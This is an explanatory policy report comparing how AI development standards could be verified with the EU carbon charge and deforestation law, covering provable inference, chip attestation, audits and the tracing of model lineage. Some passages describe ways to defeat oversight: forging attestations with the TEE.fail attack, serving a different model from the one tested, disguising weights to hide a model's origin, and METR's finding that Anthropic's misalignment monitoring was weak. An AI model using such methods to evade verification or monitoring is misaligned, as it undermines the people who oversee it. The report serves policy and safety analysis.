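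Proofs about a finished model's answers have advanced further. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic collaborators released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a fingerprint, and then issues a proof with each reply. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. The initial commitment took about 39 minutes. After that, one high-end chip handled about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Throughput per chip was roughly 72 times lower than when running the model normally, and 94 times lower under the heaviest load. If training proofs carried the same 72-fold overhead, proving the 69-day run above would take more than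 13 years on the same chips.

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then serve customers another one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate goal from locating chips and ruling out large secret training runs. FlashProve does not show how a developer trained a model, but a regulator could occasionally buy a reply as an ordinary customer and use FlashProve to check that it came from the approved model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. FlashProve's developers warn that its paper, formal proof and working code may not match exactly, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

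### Hardware attestation

A chip can also provide evidence of the work it has done. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and publishes a matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip computes fingerprints of the software it has loaded and signs them with the secret key. An outsider uses the public key to check that a genuine chip signed the fingerprints and that the software is the approved version. Nvidia already sells AI chips that do this, mainly so that customers can trust rented machines with private data. For training, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes hardware-backed "workload certificates".

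Cloud customers use attestation to protect themselves from whoever runs the data centre, but under an AI development standard, the developer may own the data centre and have years of private access to the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors and used them to forge attestations. A developer could easily afford this equipment, so inspectors would also need seals, cameras or surprise visits.

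Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so a developer could run the declared training on monitored machines and something else on other machines. This is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines six layers of checks. Some are inside the chip, some use separate devices such as taps on the network cables, and some depend on people. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. Many of the technologies still need building or stress-testing, according to the study.

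### Moonshot's filtering claim

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because anyone would be able to download the model. The company said it had removed the material from both the training text and the practice environments for reinforcement learning, InternetUA reported in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material included solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

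Maier pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers at the time. The company published the weights on 4 November, which made some of its claims easier to test than others.

| Moonshot's claim | What would confirm it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The released model solves 81% of the tasks | The released weights and the in-house test | Anyone has the weights; Moonshot has the test |
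| A version without the cuts solves 90.5% | The weights of that version | Moonshot |
| Moonshot removed the material from training | The data and filter logs, with proof that they belong to this run | Moonshot |
| The removal caused the lower score | Both versions, and evidence that nothing else differed | Moonshot |

Outsiders can measure hacking ability. British and American government institutes jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3 on a public set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, The Decoder reported. They found it well behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The same test on K3.1 Pro would give an independent score, but outsiders could not tell from that score whether filtering, refusal training or a lack of practice had produced it.

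If a model's weights are open, an outsider can also train it on a modest amount of hacking material and see how quickly its score rises. A model that has only learned to hide a skill should recover it sooner than one that never had it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text had excluded material on biological threats from the start resisted up to 300 million tokens of later training on that subject. K3.1 Pro, however, shares a base with K3, so it may retain whatever K3 learned about hacking from its first training run. A quick recovery would therefore not prove that Moonshot had lied about the later stages.

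The filtered model is also much better at hacking than its predecessor, which solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. Moonshot could have followed a filtering rule perfectly and still released a more dangerous model than its previous one. A limit on measured hacking ability, which is a product standard, would be more useful to a regulator concerned about hacking than proof that the filtering took place.

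### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When the evidence stays inside the company, the remaining way to check it is to send someone in. The most developed example is the work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which is the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend.

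Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

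METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May. METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence from outside the company's February report. The report had relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A carbon verifier who believed a steel mill's emissions figure but found the calculation inadequate could not sign it off. If an authority relied on METR's reviews, Anthropic would meet a legal requirement that the risk be low, but not a requirement that the company demonstrate this.

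After the October review, METR gained much deeper access. Six of its employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November with the first results, again agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a finding is useful to a regulator because it concerns a particular threshold at a particular time.

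These reviews assessed how likely a catastrophe was, which requires a great deal of judgement, rather than compliance with a development standard. Checking whether a developer finished its tests before its staff got access to the model is a narrower task, and an auditor with the access logs could probably do it in days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit, which indicate what access the auditor would need. An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks and relies on querying the model and a little inside information. Auditors get samples of training and testing logs, computing records, parts of the training data and staff interviews only at the second level, which takes at least months.

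It may also be more efficient to audit companies than models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After the pilot, METR (2026) judged that, for misalignment risks, periodic assessments of a company were much more promising than checks on a single model at its public release. Security and incident reporting are also company-wide practices. Carbon verifiers likewise visit the plant instead of following each coil it produces.

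### Trade secrets and the supply of auditors

A steel mill's fuel bills are confidential, but the verifier can read them in private and certify one number. AI auditors have more trouble reporting a conclusion without revealing confidential information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish because it is commercially valuable, and much of the evidence needed to verify compliance with a development standard is of this kind.

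METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redactions can limit a published audit. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure about it. A foreign authority would have to trust METR's judgement because it couldn't assess that evidence itself. Under the current arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides which passages fall within the agreed categories for redaction.

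An authority could ask to see the evidence itself. Developers would worry that a foreign government might pass their methods to a local rival, and some trade agreements restrict demands for source code. Zero-knowledge proofs would let developers prove claims without revealing the underlying evidence, but they are still far too slow for training.

Whether METR is independent enough for such a role is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees. It takes no cash from the companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Gyges also objects that METR has no authority of its own, because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time,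 whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply do what the company wants, but the objection about authority still stands. A steel mill also picks its own verifier, but a national body has examined that verifier and can withdraw its accreditation.

There are also very few people who can do this work. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models. If ten developers each needed a resident team of six, they would need 60 specialists, more than METR's entire staff. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Large accounting or security firms could probably train people fairly quickly to check access logs and weight security. Judging the quality of a test for dangerous abilities takes rarer skills, and AI companies compete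 to hire the people who have them.

### A penal default without a unit

The Commission could set high default values for the carbon charge because importers had already reported emissions figures to it. No similar data exist for the security of model weights or the quality of testing, so an authority has no obvious way to decide how bad to assume an undocumented developer's practices are, or how much to charge for the difference.

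Computing power is the exception. If a developer refused to document a training run, the authority could assume that all its chips had run at full speed for the whole year. For the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 13 times the true figure. If a higher total brought heavier duties, the developer would have a good reason to produce its records. But this default would give it a reason to disclose only the size of the run, not whether it had filtered the data or guarded the weights.

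For those standards, the default would have to be a consequence rather than a number. The authority might presume that the developer had done no testing and keep the model off the market until an approved tester had examined it. A three-month delay would be expensive in an industry where new models appear every few months, but the examination would produce some of the missing evidence. It would not help with weight security, because a later test can't show whether somebody had already copied the weights. In that case, the authority would have to choose between excluding the model and accepting the developer's promise to improve its security.

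Exclusion encourages disclosure only if honest developers can prove they complied. Exporters of clean electricity to the EU could hardly ever prove that their electricity was clean. An AI rule that required proof of the entire training history would have the same defect today, because even a careful developer could not supply it. Developers could already meet a rule that required fingerprints filed on the day, access logs and an auditor's visit, though it would leave more room for deception.

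## The EU deforestation regulation

The EU's deforestation law looks at the history of the land where a product was grown, rather than at measured emissions as the carbon charge does. Coffee is legal only if the land it grew on has not been converted from forest to farmland since the end of 2020, so the importer has to know where the beans came from.

### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023) covers seven commodities (cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood) and a list of products made from them, such as chocolate and tyres. Between 2015 and 2020 these commodities caused more than 4 million hectares of deforestation a year, about 70 percent of the forest lost to farming, according to the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026). The rules apply equally to goods produced in the EU.

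A product must be deforestation-free, its producers must have obeyed the law of their own country, and a due diligence statement must cover it.

A product is deforestation-free if it comes from land that nobody has converted from forest to agriculture after 31 December 2020. Clearing forest for agriculture after that date permanently disqualifies the land's crops, even if the farmer had a valid local permit. A forest is an area of more than half a hectare with trees above 5 metres and a canopy covering more than 10 percent of the ground. Oil palm plantations and coffee grown under shade trees count as farmland, so a company can fell old palms and replant. Wood must also come from forests that the harvest has not degraded.

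The legality condition covers land rights, environmental protection, labour, tax, corruption and the consent of Indigenous peoples. Compliance is hard to prove, since an importer in Hamburg can't easily find out whether a farmer in Honduras pays the right taxes. The Commission's latest guidance lets importers start with public reports about the producing country. They need detailed evidence only if those reports point to a higher risk.

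The responsible company first collects the evidence, including the coordinates of every plot. It then assesses the risk that the goods break the rules, considering local deforestation, corruption, forged documents and the chance that somebody mixed in goods of unknown origin. If the risk is more than negligible, the company must either reduce it, perhaps by paying for an audit, or not sell the goods. A sustainability certificate can support this assessment but can't replace it. Finally, the company files its statement in an EU computer system and gets a reference number, which customs officers require before they release the goods.

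The work required of companies depends on the country they buy from. The Commission classes each country as low, standard or high risk, based mainly on its rates of deforestation and farmland expansion. Companies buying from low-risk countries still need coordinates but can usually skip the risk assessment. The Commission published its list in May 2025 and put more countries in the low-risk class than it had first expected. Some companies and the US government want to add a no-risk class, but the Commission has not proposed one.

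### Inspections and penalties

Each year, national authorities must check at least 1 percent of the companies handling goods from low-risk countries, 3 percent for standard-risk countries and 9 percent for high-risk countries. For high-risk countries, they must also check at least 9 percent of the quantity of goods. These minimums apply separately to each commodity.

Inspectors first check the company's documents. If they have questions about the documents, they can consult satellite images, test the chemistry or DNA of the goods, or visit the farm. A visit outside the EU requires the host government's agreement.

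Each member state must set its maximum fine at 4 percent or more of a company's annual EU turnover. Authorities can also confiscate the goods and the income from them, and temporarily ban repeat offenders from the market. For an importer with €50 million in annual EU sales, a 4 percent fine would be €2 million. If inspectors checked a random 3 percent of companies each year, this importer could expect a check about once in 33 years. Even if every check found a violation and led to that fine, the expected fine would be only €60,000 a year.

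The actual deterrent should be stronger, because authorities must choose whom to inspect based on risk. They must also assess any evidence that someone sends them against a company, so an environmental group with satellite images of a cleared plantation could prompt an inspection.

Customs officers will play a limited part at first, because the automatic link that would show them which statements inspectors have flagged is not due until December 2029.

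### One bag of coffee from 400 farms

A cooperative of 400 smallholders, each with about a hectare of coffee, might supply a roaster in Italy. Before the harvest, the cooperative's staff visit every farm and record its position with a phone. The law requires latitude and longitude to six decimal places, or about 11 centimetres, although a phone's reading is often off by several metres. A single point is enough for a plot of up to 4 hectares, but a larger plot needs an outline of its boundary. The staff also collect evidence that each farmer has a right to use the land.

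At harvest, the farmers carry their coffee cherries to a washing station, where a clerk weighs each delivery and records who brought it. Workers then tip the cherries into a shared tank, after which nobody can tell one farm's coffee from another's. A mill removes the husks and sorts the beans by size, and the exporter blends several batches and fills 60-kilogram bags. Each bag holds roughly 400,000 beans, which could have come from any of the 400 farms.

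The law allows this mixing if the importer can list every plot the crop may have come from. The data file for the bag therefore contains 400 locations, along with the harvest dates, the quantity, the country of production and the supplier's name. Traders in bulk goods may also list more plots than they used, which helps when a silo holds crops from thousands of farms.

But a longer list of plots is more likely to include one that breaks the rule. If one farmer cleared forest in 2022, the whole shipment fails, because nobody can pick that farmer's beans out of the blend. Even if only one plot in 200 has this problem, a list of 400 has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰) of including at least one. The cooperative has to find those plots before the cherries reach the tank.

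The weakest point is therefore the journey from the farm to the washing station. A roadside trader may buy cherries from 20 farmers and deliver them in one truck without recording whose they are. A farmer with an approved plot may also sell a neighbour's cherries as their own. The cooperative can compare each farmer's deliveries with a normal harvest. This would expose a farmer who delivers three times what the plot could grow, but it would probably miss one who adds 10 percent.

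Honduras has already shipped fully traceable coffee to the EU, including beans from smallholders, according to the Commission. *EUDR is Accelerating Farm Modernization, But Threats to Smallholders Remain* (Weiss, 2026) describes the Honduran farmers' progress but also raises concerns about access to the technology and control of the data. Ethiopia may find tracing harder. A briefing by the research institute ODI Global warns that the country could lose up to $453 million in coffee exports, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Coffee Sector Faces $453 Million Export Risk Under EU Deforestation Rules* (2026). The EU buys around 30 percent of the coffee Ethiopia exports. The briefing attributes this risk to difficulties in tracing coffee to individual farms and documenting the legal use of land.

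An exporter that cannot document every farm can drop the undocumented ones, including farms that caused no deforestation. It can also keep its coffee for Europe separate, but that requires separate tanks, storage and records. The research group Trase found that for companies sending most of their coffee to the EU, it would often be cheaper to make all of it comply (Angel, 2026, *EU deforestation law to force compliance even on non-EU coffee supply chains*).

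### Checking a plot from space

Unlike the carbon charge, this law can draw on satellites for an independent record of past conditions at the production site. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has combined several satellite datasets into a map of the world's forests in 2020, divided into squares 10 metres wide.

To check a farm, an inspector places its coordinates on a map of land cover in 2020. If the plot was already farmland then, nobody can have deforested it since. If it was forest, the inspector looks at later images to see whether the trees are still standing. Rows of young coffee on a plot that was forest in 2020 almost certainly violate the rule.

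The map can show farms as forest, or forest as open land. Coffee and cocoa often grow beneath tall shade trees, which look like forest from above although the law treats the land as a farm. If 3 percent of such farms were mapped as forest, 12 honest farmers in the cooperative of 400 would come under suspicion. In dry, open woodland, the map may show grassland where trees cover 15 percent of the ground, which is enough for the law to count it as forest. A farmer could then clear that land without being flagged.

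Small plots are especially difficult. A square half-hectare field covers about 49 squares on the map, and roughly half lie along its edge, where one square may contain both crops and a neighbour's trees. A single coordinate doesn't show where the field ends, and one that is 50 metres off may fall in the wrong field. Clouds can also hide tropical land for weeks, which makes it harder to date a clearing.

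The legal test concerns how people use the land, so even a perfect image of tree cover would not settle every case. A forest that loggers have cut and left to grow back still counts as a forest, though it looks bare for years. The Commission intends its map to support risk assessment and corrects it as users report mistakes. When a farmer disputes the map, someone has to look at sharper images or visit the farm.

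Satellites also can't show whether the beans in the bag grew on the plot in the statement. An exporter could attach the coordinates of a deforestation-free farm to coffee from a cleared hillside, and an inspector checking those coordinates would find no deforestation. Tracing the beans to their plot still depends on the washing station's records.

### Why the EU postponed the law twice

The law was due to apply from 30 December 2024, but the EU had not finished preparing. The Commission launched the computer system on 4 December and did not publish the list of country risks until May 2025. After companies and governments asked for more time, the European Parliament and the Council postponed the start by a year.

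In October 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the law again, this time because it expected an overload of the computer system in which companies file statements about their goods. It had built the system on an existing platform for animal and plant health certificates. In April 2025 the Commission had told companies that one statement a year could be enough to cover all their goods, but many had already connected their stock-keeping software to the system and were preparing to file for every batch or shipment. Some large groups filed even when goods moved between their own subsidiaries.

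Large companies further down the supply chain also had to file statements, which multiplied the total. The Commission's later cost study assumed that a business handles 42 shipments a year on average. If an importer, a roaster and a supermarket each filed for 42 shipments, they would send 126 statements, compared with three if each filed once a year. Automatic filing cost the companies very little, but the Commission's computers had to process every statement. By the third quarter of 2025, the Commission was forecasting far more statements than it had planned for.

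Some environmental campaigners saw the computer problem as a pretext for weakening the law. Pressure to weaken it predated the Commission's proposal. In September, Sweden (2025) had called for companies to be allowed to rely on their suppliers' due diligence, citing competitiveness and paperwork. The Commission also had a general target of cutting companies' administrative costs by 25 percent, which its proposal mentioned alongside the computer overload.

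The overload was probably real, since the Commission later closed the system for changes and increased its capacity. But it explains only part of the delay. The Commission had proposed that large and medium-sized companies start on time, on 30 December 2025, with inspections following six months later, and that only micro and small companies get another year. Parliament and the Council gave all companies the extra year, a longer delay than the Commission had said the system needed.

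The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), which made the delay law, took effect on 26 December, four days before the old deadline. Some companies had opposed reopening the law because they wanted certainty. Those that had prepared early had to wait another year for any advantage over competitors that had not.

### The December 2025 revision

The main change placed the duty of due diligence on the first company to sell a product in the EU. Companies that buy from it now mainly have to keep records.

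| Company | Original duty | Duty since the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Importer of coffee beans | Do due diligence and file a statement | Unchanged |
| Large roaster supplied by the importer | Confirm the importer's due diligence and file its own statement | Register and keep the importer's reference number |
| Large supermarket supplied by the roaster | Confirm earlier due diligence and file its own statement | Register and keep its supplier's details |
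| Small forester in a low-risk country selling their own timber | Do due diligence and file statements with coordinates | File one simple declaration, with a postal address if preferred |

This removes a lot of duplicated work, since three companies checking the same 400 coordinates are unlikely to learn three times as much as one. But the importer may be a small firm with little influence over an exporter, while the roaster buys thousands of tonnes and could insist on better records. The revision's preamble acknowledges that large companies further down the chain have significant influence.

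The new arrangement also makes a missing statement easier to overlook. Under the Commission's guidance, a roaster need not ask for a reference number. If none arrives, a roaster acting in good faith may assume that its supplier was not the first seller. A large roaster must investigate only if it receives a well-founded complaint or other sign of a violation.

Only small producers in low-risk countries can use the simple declaration. A grower with a farm of the same size in a standard-risk country usually has no direct duty, because an importer files the statement. The importer still needs the farm's coordinates, however. The revision also removed printed books and newspapers from the law.

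### The estimated cost

The Commission estimates that all the changes since 2023 have cut companies' annual costs from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion. It calculated this by multiplying the number of companies of each kind by an average cost. It assumes that compliance costs an importer €10,000 a year if it buys from standard-risk or high-risk countries, and half as much if it buys from low-risk countries. The original figure for a small producer was €500.

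The Commission then adjusted these figures for each change. It assumed that filing statements makes up about 11 percent of the cost of due diligence. Replacing 42 statements a year with one saves 41/42 of that, or 10.7 percent of the total. The share of importers buying from low-risk countries rose from 20 to 51 percent after the Commission drew up its list. Small producers' costs fell by 95 percent because the model assumes they will update their declaration only once in 20 years. Costs for companies further down the chain also fell by 95 percent, before some smaller reductions. Changes to the product list cut the number of importers from 352,000 to 275,000, and exemptions for waste, packaging and similar items took off another 6.8 percent.

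By a rough calculation from these inputs, importers' costs fall from about €3.2 billion to €1.7 billion, and other companies' costs fall from about €4.9 billion to €0.3 billion. Most of the saving therefore goes to companies that no longer have to do much, and tracing goods abroad remains expensive.

The totals are also uncertain because the €10,000 figure is the central estimate in a range from €1,000 to €15,000. The estimate excludes one-off spending on software and training. It also counts only companies with duties under the law, so it leaves out others that bear costs, such as a foreign cooperative that maps its members' farms and sells to an importer.

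The Commission compares these costs with estimated benefits of €7 billion a year. It values 208,000 hectares of saved forest at €10,000 each and 49 million tonnes of avoided emissions at €100 a tonne. Because it assumes that all the deforestation linked to the covered goods is avoided, the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### Readiness before 30 December 2026

In May 2026 the Commission decided against proposing another change to the main law. *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (Condon, 2026) reported that a briefing for Australian exporters in late September seemed to remove any doubt about the start date. The date had not changed by the end of October, according to Euronews. Most micro and small companies have until 30 June 2027, though those already covered by the EU's older timber law must start in December.

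The Commission planned to reopen the computer system in stages from June 2026, and in July it adopted measures that changed the product list and simplified the system for companies, as Executive Digest's *Bruxelas altera lista de produtos abrangidos pelo regulamento da desflorestação da UE* (2026) reported. Its May draft had proposed adding instant coffee and palm-oil soap and removing leather and retreaded tyres. Without instant coffee on the list, a factory outside the EU could process beans from cleared land and sell the powder in Europe without a statement. The EU faced the same problem with goods made from high-carbon steel. Changes to the product list take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within two months, or four if they extend the period.

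Opinions on readiness differ along the supply chain. Authorities have held trial inspections with volunteer companies, including some in the coffee trade. IEEP's *Ready for the EUDR* (2026) announced a September event in Brussels that two research institutes organised to argue that business was ready. Large companies that have paid for tracing systems have good reason to agree, since another delay would help competitors that have not. The October warning about Ethiopian coffee suggests that many farms at the other end of the chain are not ready.

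## Tracing an AI model to its sources

A bag of coffee can be traced to fixed plots of land that satellites photograph every few days. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is a training run, because that is where a developer follows or breaks the rules on data, testing and security. A hash can identify the weights from one run but can't link them to a later version, because even a little further training changes the hash completely.

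Most models on the market come from several training runs, often at different companies. This history is called the model's lineage.

### How one model descends from another

The long first training run produces a base model. Other developers can train it further, which changes most of its weights only slightly. They can also merge models that share a base, without any training, by averaging their weights, for example by taking 60 percent of each weight's value from one model and 40 percent from another.

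In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design and contain none of its weights. The answers are synthetic data, meaning training material that a model wrote. Developers also use models to rewrite textbooks and invent practice problems, so one dataset may contain the output of several models.

In an invented but realistic chain, a Chinese company trains a base model on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. A developer in Singapore trains it further on 300,000 answers from a commercial American model and publishes the resulting assistant. A software company in Lyon downloads the assistant, trains it on 20,000 insurance letters and sells access to a tool for handling claims.

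| Link | Documented | What outsiders could infer | Probably lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text to base model | The amount of text, in a technical report | Whether it contains some well-known works | The full list of documents |
| Base model to assistant | The base model's name, if the developer gives it | The base model, by comparing weights | Little |
| American model to assistant | Often nothing | Perhaps the teacher's identity | Which answers the developer used, and how many |
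| Assistant to claims tool | The Lyon company's private records | The assistant, by comparing answers | Little, if the company keeps its records |

The tool is derived from American, Chinese and Singaporean models, which would complicate any ban based on country of origin. The Lyon company also has less influence over its suppliers than a coffee importer, which can refuse to buy from an exporter who won't provide coordinates. The Lyon company paid nothing for the assistant and has no contract with its developer, who has none with the Chinese company.

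### What developers document

Developers usually describe a published model on a web page called a model card. An AI bill of materials puts similar information into a standard format that software can read. It can list the base model, datasets, licence and known limitations.

Both are largely voluntary, and most are incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 models that had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. About 73 percent of the models had a licence, 39 percent named a dataset and 10 percent had any assessment of safety risks. Almost every entry had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text.

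The generating software found no statement of intended use for any of the models, so it may have missed some information. Parentage is also poorly documented. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier measurement that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face name no parent model. The site does not check the parents that developers name.

A developer can also sign the weights, much as a chip signs its attestations. The signature protects the Lyon company against a tampered download, but it does not prove which earlier models the model was built from. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that goes further by producing a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the datasets. A developer could still leave a dataset out, so an auditor would need the stronger proofs of training records.

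### Comparing weights

When the documents are missing or false, an investigator can compare the models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Models further trained from the same base keep most of its weight pattern.

The simplest test takes the numbers at the same positions in both files and calculates their cosine similarity:

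similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights at position i in the two models. The result is 1 for identical files and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool combines this test with three others and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, which takes about two minutes.

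In a trial on real models, the tool identified the correct parent in all 13 cases and made no false match among 107 pairs of unrelated models. The result is good, but the sample is small. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, a tool that wrongly matches nearly 3 percent of unrelated pairs could still have made no false matches in this trial.

The same tool can recover the proportions in which models were merged. If a merge is 36 percent model A, 34 percent B and 30 percent C, approximately the same proportions hold at each position in the file. The tool samples about half a million positions and finds the proportions that fit best. For a real merge with those published proportions, it recovered 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. But the investigator has to supply a list of possible parents. In another case, where the list left out the true parent, the tool gave a grandparent a weight of 44 percent.

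Other tests can link models of different sizes, whose weights cannot be matched one to one. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) calculate the overall magnitude of the weights in each layer and compare how it changes from layer to layer in the two models. On more than 110 pairs, this method separated models with a shared base from those that only belonged to the same product series. It also distinguished models in the same series from independent ones better than older methods did, one of which performed worse than chance.

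Ordinary further training rarely defeats these tests. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), related pairs of models scored at least 0.97 and unrelated pairs at most 0.23. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that extensive further training lowered two older similarity scores for some models, and that pruning, which deletes part of a model to make it smaller, reduced one of them almost to zero. Tests based on patterns of activity inside the model may hold up better. In *FNF* (2026), one still identified the original model after further training on 700 billion tokens.

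Someone can hide a model's origin by reordering or rotating its weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged but makes a position-by-position comparison useless. This costs less than retraining the model. Some tests still work after such a change, but Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that theirs would withstand every disguise. Their tool also found no match for a model whose developer had expanded it from 32 layers to 48.

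The greatest practical limit on these tests is access to the model's weights. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but an authority investigating the Lyon company's tool would need the company to hand over the weights or let an inspector run the tests on its premises.

### Comparing answers

An investigator who can only use a model as a customer can compare its answers with those of a possible parent, a model it may have been derived from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses prompts with no obvious continuation, since nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" with the same word. The test records the first token each model produces and counts how often the model under investigation matches the possible parent. It also counts how often that model matches a set of unrelated models, to show how much agreement to expect by coincidence.

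Suppose the suspect model's outputs match the possible parent's on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest unrelated model's on 310. If the true match rates were equal, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million comparisons.

With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models in two collections totalling more than 600 models. The parent models it identified were correct 90 to 95 percent of the time. That error rate is tolerable for choosing whom to inspect but too high for banning a product. When the investigator already suspected a particular parent, almost all matches were correct.

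More prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because models trained on similar text tend to give similar answers. The choice of unrelated models matters even more. When only four were used, chosen at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the named parents were correct.

Further training weakens this test because it directly changes the model's answers. Another model agreed with the suspect more than its true parent did in 7 percent of cases in one collection and 11 percent in the other. Nikolić and colleagues expect more misses after heavy retraining, and they did not test developers who deliberately disguised their models. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so error rates may differ for the much larger models that a safety rule would mainly concern.

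*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes evidence that is harder to dismiss. Developers shuffle their training data, and a model keeps slightly stronger traces of the examples it saw late in training. If a suspect model's text shows the same pattern of stronger and weaker traces, coincidence is unlikely, because an independent developer would have used a different order. The test works only if the original developer recorded the order and will share it.

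A developer can also prepare for a dispute by building an identifying pattern into a model's answers before release. The pattern in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes a string of bits that identifies the owner. Nearly all the bits survived further training on three common instruction datasets, though heavy pruning damaged some.

### Distillation breaks the chain

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because the student model is trained on the teacher's outputs and never has its weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made one of its smaller models by training a model from Alibaba's Qwen series on answers from DeepSeek-R1. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, this model scored 0.98 when compared with a Qwen model, which correctly identifies Alibaba as a source but misses DeepSeek's contribution. Similarly, the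 test in *SELF* (2025) identified the model from which FuseLLM-7B started but missed two others that contributed only through their outputs.

A watermark can partly restore the link between a student model and the teacher model whose text it was trained on. The teacher's owner uses a secret key to influence the choice among likely words, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. A student that trains on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

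A test developed at Meta collects answers from the suspect model, and answers from the teacher model watermarked with either the real key or one of perhaps 999 decoy keys. For each set of answers, the test calculates how training on that text would change the weights of a small separate model. It then removes the changes that any text on the subject would cause and ranks the keys by how closely their remaining changes match the suspect's. If the suspect was not trained on the teacher's watermarked answers, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first with 999 decoys.

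At that false-alarm rate, the test detected 79 percent of 1,200 distilled models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45 percent when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Compression, pruning and reinforcement learning did not remove the signal. More training on ordinary text can weaken it in the student's answers, although it remains detectable in the weights. The main experiments covered only mathematical reasoning and student models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. The test also requires cooperation from the teacher model's owner, which will often be the company making the accusation.

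Without a watermark, an investigator can look for a change between two versions of the suspect. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, give both versions answers from several possible teachers and calculate:

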